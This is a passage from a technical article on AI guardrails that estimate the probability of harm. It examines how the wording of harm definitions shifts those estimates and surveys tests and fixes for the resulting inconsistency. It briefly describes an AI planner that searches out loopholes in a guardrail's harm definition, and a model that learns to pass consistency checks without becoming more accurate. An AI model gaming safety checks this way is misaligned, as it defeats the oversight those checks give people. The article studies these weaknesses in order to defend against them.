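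For catastrophic harms, the extra refusals may well be justified, since one wrong release could do irreversible damage. The average seems more sensible for advice about moving furniture, because it gives unlikely readings some influence without letting any one of them determine the result.

### Do precise definitions remove the problem?

Designers could write down exactly what they mean by harm instead of relying on a predictor's guess about an adverb. If harm is "someone spends a night in hospital", the piano answer gets 0.4 percent and the guardrail releases it. If harm is "someone breaks a bone or gets a deep cut", the answer gets 1.0 percent and the guardrail withholds it. The decision still depends on the definition, but the designers choose the boundary openly and can check the estimates against records.

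The drawback of a sharp boundary is that it separates nearly identical harms. Suppose the definition requires at least 24 hours in hospital, and the guardrail withholds any answer whose probability of harm is above 0.5 percent. One answer has a 0.6 percent chance of causing a stay that long and a 0.1 percent chance of causing a stay of 20 to 24 hours. For another answer, those chances are 0.4 percent and 3 percent. The guardrail withholds the first answer and releases the second, although the second is nearly five times as likely to put somebody in hospital for at least 20 hours. A predictor that interpreted "seriously injured" sensibly would treat stays of 23 and 25 hours almost alike.

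The gap matters more if another AI is searching for plans that the guardrail will accept. Bengio and colleagues compare the difficulty of specifying acceptable behaviour to that of writing laws without loopholes. They also retell an apocryphal story about a nail factory that made huge quantities of tiny, useless nails when its quota was set by number, and enormous, equally useless ones when the quota changed to weight. Under the 24-hour definition, a search could favour plans whose victims leave hospital after 23 hours or never go. Vague wording doesn't prevent this, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a capable planner could also exploit a small ambiguity.

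Numerical cutoffs create the same difficulty for large harms. In the 2026 paper's mental-health example, a chatbot severely harms *N* users. To illustrate how rare a predictor that allowed this would be, Bengio and colleagues imagine 100 users with 100 safety-critical turns each, so 10,000 errors must all go the wrong way. If each had an independent chance of 1 in 100, the probability would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They stress that these numbers are only illustrative. With 10 users, the same calculation gives 10<sup>−2,000</sup>. A higher *N* makes a dangerous predictor look rarer, but if *N* is 100, severely harming 99 people wouldn't meet the definition.

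Making a phrase more precise can also leave its meaning less firmly anchored in common usage. People have written about serious injuries in many contexts, but hardly anyone has written about "an injury requiring at least 24 consecutive hours of inpatient care", so the predictor would have to work out the meaning of that phrase from its parts. Those parts can be vague too, since hospitals may disagree about whether a night on an observation ward is inpatient care.

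Some precise rules cannot be enforced without error. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a language model that can produce any finite text. It proves that a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can always decide whether an output breaks the policy. For example, a ban on programs that would ever delete a file if run on a computer with unlimited memory is precise, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it breaks the ban. For policies like this, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

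The theorem concerns policies about outputs, and a guardrail that estimates probabilities isn't claimed to be perfect. The paper also acknowledges that many useful policies are decidable. But the theorem means that writing a precise definition and applying it without error are separate problems. The paper adds that even a guardrail that stops every unsafe output could create risk by blocking helpful ones, such as advice that would improve the chances of a man with chest pain.

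## Testing for wording effects and reducing them

A developer can measure wording effects without waiting for harm to occur, because most measurements compare a predictor's estimates with each other rather than with outcomes. Bengio and colleagues propose such tests in their 2026 paper to check the assumption that a predictor understands sentences as their writers intended.

One proposal uses *minimal pairs*, which are pairs of questions that differ in only one word or phrase. For example, "a man was injured at the sawmill" and "a newspaper reported that a man was injured at the sawmill" may have different probabilities. Bengio and colleagues also suggest checking that paraphrases and translations get the same probability, and that the estimates are consistent when statements contradict or entail each other. One statement entails another if the first can't be true unless the second is, so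 an entailment test covers the containment rule. Bengio and colleagues give no procedure or pass mark, so a developer would have to supply both.

### A test for one harm definition

Suppose a guardrail uses the predicate "someone is seriously injured or killed" and the absolute rule, with a refusal threshold of 1 percent. The developer keeps the requests, answers, instructions and model version fixed, and changes only the predicate. The test needs

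- paraphrases, such as "at least one person is killed or seriously injured",
- a ladder of nested harms, from "someone is injured or killed" through the original predicate to "someone is killed", and
- an unpacked version, such as "someone is seriously injured or killed by burns, a fall, an allergic reaction or in any other way".

As with the British road statistics, the words "or killed" keep the ladder nested. The predictor answers each question about ten times, each time in a new conversation, and can use decimals. Most of the requests should have estimates near the threshold, because a change of wording rarely affects the decision when the estimate is far from it. The developer should also decide in advance how much variation is acceptable, as Dixon did. Otherwise, the developer may choose a limit because the predictor meets it.

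The figures below are invented. Each is an average over ten runs, wording A is the original predicate, and B and C are paraphrases.

| Request | Injured or killed | Serious, A | Serious, B | Serious, C | Serious, unpacked | Killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-fry a turkey | 5.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| Change a tyre beside a motorway | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
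| Remove a wasps' nest | 8.0% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Sharpen a kitchen knife | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.001% |

The **spread across paraphrases** is a request's highest log-odds under wordings A, B and C minus its lowest. It is 0.49 for the turkey, 0.61 for the tyre and 0.41 for each of the others, an average of 0.48.

Some spread would appear even if wording had no effect, because a language model's answers vary from run to run. If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds, three averages of ten runs each will typically have a spread of about 0.16, so the spread of 0.48 here is well above what chance would produce. The developer can measure the spread due to chance directly by running wording A 30 times and splitting the answers into three batches of ten.

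**Containment violations.** Each request has four wordings for serious harm. The estimate for each wording should be no higher than the one for "injured or killed" and no lower than the one for "killed", which makes 32 comparisons in all. One fails, because the tyre request gets 1.1 percent for serious harm under wording C but only 0.9 percent for "injured or killed". So about 3 percent of the comparisons fail, and this one fails by 0.2 percentage points. Developers should report both the frequency and the size of violations, since many tiny violations and a few large ones can produce the same average.

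**Changed refusals.** The guardrail releases the turkey and tyre answers under wordings A and B but withholds them under C, so paraphrasing changes the decision for two of the four requests. That share would be close to zero in a sample full of requests far from the threshold, such as those about sharpening knives, so it means little unless the developer also reports how many requests were near the threshold. Unpacking the original predicate raises all four estimates but changes only the turkey decision.

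Changes between levels of the ladder don't belong in this count, because each level names a different harm.

To test a guardrail that uses the relative rule, the developer gets estimates with and without the answer under every wording, then measures how much the rise in log-odds varies across wordings. The rise is used because it doesn't change when a wording shifts the log-odds of both estimates equally.

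### Checking the size of the drop

The containment test can't show whether the estimate drops by the right amount from one level to the next. To check this, the developer can also ask how likely it is that at least one person is killed or seriously injured, given that someone is injured or killed. Multiplying this severity share by the broader estimate should give the narrower one. If the predictor gives a share of 10 percent for the turkey, the product is 0.5 percent, well below the 0.8 to 1.3 percent the predictor gave when asked directly.

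This is a version of a check that Paleka and colleagues ran on their forecasters. Forecasters that broke the multiplication rule more tended to be less accurate, with correlations of 0.92 for questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 for questions from news articles, both much higher than the correlations for paraphrases. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters and that better models may simply do better on everything. Still, this seems like a good choice if a developer has time for only one extra test.

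Where records exist, as they do for British road casualties, the developer should also compare the predictor's severity share with the real one.

### Training a model to reconcile forecasts

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough attempt to repair incoherent forecasts. They started with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and asked it yes-or-no questions from the ForecastBench collection, about events such as elections and economic figures. The model could search the web for news published before each question.

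For each question, another language model wrote a cluster of related questions. A cluster could include questions about the opposite event, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of increasingly general events. The average cluster had about seven questions. A language model checked the relationships between the questions, and the researchers found no mistakes when they reviewed 150 of the groups it had approved.

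GPT-5.1 answered every question separately and gave its reasoning. Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to produce a new probability for each question from all the questions, estimates and reasoning in its cluster. The training rewarded accuracy, coherence and closeness to GPT-5.1's original estimates roughly equally.

They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 4 percent scores 0.0016 if the event doesn't happen and 0.9216 if it does. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

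On 1,587 test questions, the smaller model improved the Brier score by 9.3 percent, from 0.152 to 0.138. It also reduced the average size of containment violations by 82.5 percent, from about 1.9 to 0.3 percentage points. This average would also fall if every violation remained but became smaller, so 82.5 percent is not the share of violations eliminated.

The table compares this method with simpler ones and with versions that lack one of its parts. Negative numbers are improvements on GPT-5.1's original forecasts.

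| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in average size of containment violations |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −82.5% |
| Trained without a penalty for incoherence | −9.7% | −37.4% |
| Reads ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −49.8% |
| Doesn't read GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −79.4% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs, with no smaller model | −6.6% | −53.5% |
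| Smallest change that makes the estimates coherent | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 revises the whole cluster itself | +4.0% | −100% |

Yuan and colleagues' method improves both coherence and accuracy, as they claim, but the table suggests that most of the gain in accuracy doesn't come from coherence. The Brier score stayed about the same when they removed the penalty for incoherence, and when they replaced the related questions with repeated runs. Taking away GPT-5.1's reasoning removed most of the improvement in accuracy but hardly affected coherence. The smaller model apparently became more accurate mainly by learning from past outcomes how to weigh GPT-5.1's arguments.

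Averaging ten runs is much simpler than training another model. It improved coherence less than the full method did, but the difference in accuracy between the two was small enough to be due to chance.

*Projection* makes estimates coherent by changing them as little as possible. In an example from the paper, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40 percent chance of winning at least 1 percent of the vote and a 50 percent chance of winning at least 5 percent. Projection changes both to 45 percent. This improves both estimates if the true probabilities are 50 and 40 percent, but if they are 40 and 30 percent, it makes the first estimate wrong when it had been exactly right.

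The same procedure would change the tyre estimates under wording C from 0.9 percent for any harm and 1.1 percent for serious harm to 1.0 percent for both. The new estimates would satisfy the containment rule but imply that every injury beside a motorway is serious or fatal. Projection only moves estimates as far as the rules of probability require, and those rules contain no information about how bad accidents tend to be.

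The study doesn't show whether the method would reduce the spread between a guardrail's estimates under wordings A, B and C, because none of its relationships was a paraphrase. The method also needs known outcomes for training, which a developer could collect for kitchen accidents but not for catastrophes.

The Brier score is also a poor guide for rare harms. If the true probability is 2 percent and the forecast is 0.1 percent, the expected score rises by only about 0.0004, less than 0.3 percent of GPT-5.1's average score. A model trained on this score could underestimate a rare danger by a factor of 20 with almost no penalty. For a guardrail, a developer would do better to use a score that penalizes confident errors about rare events more heavily, such as one based on the logarithm of the probability.

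### Averaging over paraphrases

Developers can also average a model's estimates over different wordings instead of over repeated runs of the same one. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that sampling a language model's answers across paraphrases improved calibration without reducing accuracy. The paper argues that a model's uncertainty under one prompt may not reflect its uncertainty about what the prompt means.

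The reason it can help is that each estimate contains several kinds of error. In log-odds, one can write an estimate under wording *i* as

estimate = correct value + shared bias + effect of wording *i* + random noise

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.25 for wording effects and 0.3 for noise, and that all the errors are independent. Averaging ten runs of a single wording reduces only the noise, so the average has a standard deviation of √(0.25² + 0.3²/10), or about 0.27. Averaging one run each of ten wordings reduces both errors and gives √(0.25²/10 + 0.3²/10), or about 0.12. Both methods take ten runs, so a developer who can do ten runs should usually run ten paraphrases once each.

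Neither kind of averaging removes the shared bias. If the predictor overestimates accidents by a factor of two under every wording, the average will also be about double the correct value. The independence assumption may fail too. If all ten paraphrases contain the word "killed", and that word leads the model to base its estimates on unusually bad accidents, the ten estimates will partly share the same error.

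The averaging method can also change a decision. For the turkey request, the ordinary average of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.3 percent is exactly 1 percent, so the guardrail withholds the answer. Averaging the log-odds instead gives about 0.98 percent, so the guardrail releases it. Neither method is clearly wrong, so the developer should choose one before looking at the results.

Better agreement between paraphrases also doesn't guarantee that forecasts improve in other ways. Paleka and colleagues tested merged forecasts and found that they didn't reliably do better on other kinds of consistency check.

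### Several estimates in one answer

Asking the model for several estimates at once takes less compute than running it several times, but the estimates depend on each other because the model writes the second after the first. Jhang (2026) tested this method in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, using problems whose correct answers follow from the numbers given.

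Some of the problems required the model to update a probability after new evidence. Others presented the same facts as either success rates or failure rates, followed by the same question, so any difference between the answers was description dependence. The figures below are averages over four models, in percentage points.

| What the model had to give | Error when updating | Gap between the two descriptions |
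|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| One estimate, after working through the arithmetic | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Several estimates | 7.8 | 0.2 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.5 | 4.0 |

Asking for several weighted estimates instead of one cut the average gap between descriptions by more than half, though this reduction was too uncertain to meet Jhang's criteria for an improvement. The method also doubled the error on the updating problems. A developer who measured only description dependence might adopt it and end up with a much less accurate predictor.

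Asking for weights raised the error by 2.75 points, but using them in the calculation had almost no effect. Ignoring the weights and taking a plain average of the same estimates changed the error by about 0.05 points. So a seemingly harmless change to the answer format can affect the error far more than how the software later processes the answer.

Working through the arithmetic gave the best results on both measures, but the prompt included every number the model needed, as it did in Filbry and colleagues' protein experiment.

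### Asking about the whole ladder together

A predictor can more easily keep its estimates for "injured", "seriously injured" and "killed" in order if it sees all three in the same question. Filbry and colleagues found far fewer violations when models saw related questions in one conversation. Jhang compared separate and joint questions about conjunctions, such as whether a man drives a lorry and belongs to a birdwatching club. In four models, the estimate for the conjunction was 2.3 to 3.4 points higher, relative to the estimate for one of its parts, when the questions were separate.

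These differences were smaller than the 5 points that Jhang had decided in advance would matter. That limit is reasonable for everyday judgements, but it is five times a refusal threshold of 1 percent. The differences might be smaller for rarer events, which the study didn't test separately.

The reconciliation study gives a reason not to rely on this method alone. When GPT-5.1 saw a whole cluster, along with its own first estimates and the rules they had to satisfy, it removed every violation, but its Brier score became 4 percent worse. Evidently it could make the estimates consistent without being able to identify which ones to change.

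A developer can avoid containment violations without asking the model to obey any rule, by having it give probabilities for outcomes that can't happen together: nobody is hurt, people have only minor injuries, someone is seriously injured but nobody dies, or someone dies. Software scales the four numbers to add up to 100 percent, then adds the relevant ones to get the probability of each harm on the ladder. If the scaled numbers are 95, 4, 0.9 and 0.1 percent, the probability of serious injury or death is 1 percent and the probability of any harm is 5 percent. A narrower harm can never get a higher estimate than a broader one, because the broader estimate includes every number in the narrower one plus at least one more.

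Jhang's results give this approach some support. For questions with three exclusive answers, the average error was 8.7 points when the model had to make its probabilities add up to 100 percent, and 7.4 when software scaled them afterwards. Asking about each answer separately and then scaling the probabilities with software gave an average error of 7.0, which wasn't detectably better than 7.4. Scaling didn't clearly help the models pick the most likely answer more often, and none of these studies tested it on graded injuries.

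The four categories might themselves raise the total estimate for harm, because three of them describe harm and only one describes a safe outcome. Unpacking an event in this way often raises people's estimates. The developer should therefore compare the total with the estimate from a single question about any injury or death.

### Supplying base rates

A predictor that has to guess how often people hurt themselves on ladders may give a different estimate each time the wording changes. It has less to guess if the prompt includes the figure. Cho and Koshiyama's models gave coherent answers about success and failure when the prompt contained the relevant probability. Jhang found that models combined base rates and test results almost correctly when the prompt set the numbers out clearly.

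The models did much worse when the same kind of information appeared in a story. On an ordinary percentage scale, four models without explicit reasoning had average errors ranging from 6 to 33 points, while one that reasoned had an error of 0.3 points. A developer should therefore put base rates in the prompt as labelled figures and use a model that reasons before it answers.

When a prompt asks about harms at several levels of severity, it needs to include the base rate for injuries and the share of injuries that reach each level. Both figures should describe people like the user.

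A model may simply repeat a base rate supplied in the prompt. Jhang asked models factual questions after mentioning a figure that supposedly came from a random-number generator. On a logarithmic scale, Qwen3-8B's answers moved about 95 percent as far as the random figure did, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers moved very little. If the prompt contained a base rate, even a wrong one, a model like Qwen3-8B would probably give consistent estimates under every paraphrase. A simple way to test for this is to replace the base rate with an obviously irrelevant figure and check whether the estimates move toward it.

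Events such as an AI-assisted pandemic have no base rate. Supplying a base rate works best for ordinary accidents, where a mistaken release usually does the least damage.

### Leaving a margin

Designers can also accept that some wording effects will remain and lower the threshold, as Bengio and colleagues recommend. The reduction should be at least δ (delta), where the predictor's estimate is almost always within δ of the exact posterior probability.

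δ is hard to find because nobody can calculate the exact posterior. The paraphrase test gives only a minimum for it. If two wordings of one event get estimates of 0.6 and 1.1 percent, at least one must be wrong by 0.25 percentage points or more, and both could be wrong by much more.

In the invented table, the largest spread was 0.61 in log-odds. Lowering the threshold by that amount takes it from 1 percent to about 0.55 percent. Under wording A, the guardrail would then withhold any of these answers whose estimated risk under B or C was 1 percent or more. It would also withhold the turkey and tyre answers, which it previously released under wording A.

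The rule could also include a middle category. Bengio and colleagues define a classifier that answers "true" above one threshold, "false" below another and "unknown" in between. A guardrail could release answers with an estimated probability of harm below 0.55 percent, withhold those above about 1.8 percent, and send the rest to a person or a more careful system. A change of wording could still move a request across either threshold, but a request that would have been released would usually be reviewed instead of refused. This is practical only if few requests fall in the middle. Three of the four requests in the table do under wording A, but a real sample would contain many more like the one about the knife, which does not.

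### Coherent but wrong

Paleka and colleagues show that a bad forecaster can pass several consistency checks. For example, a forecaster that answers 50 percent to every question gives all paraphrases the same probability, and its estimates for an event and its opposite add up to 100 percent. They also warn that a model trained to be consistent might learn to satisfy the checks without becoming more accurate, and suggest training it against another system that searches for questions on which it will fail.

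More checks make such tricks harder, but they can't rule out every error. Suppose a predictor underestimates the risk of deep-frying a turkey by a factor of ten. It could give 0.5 percent for any injury and 0.1 percent for a serious or fatal one under every paraphrase, with a severity share of exactly 20 percent. These estimates would pass every comparison in the test, and only accident records or a knowledgeable person could show that they were too low.

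Even perfect estimates wouldn't show whether a company should try to prevent burnt hands or only serious injuries, because the same predictor could pass every test under either definition.
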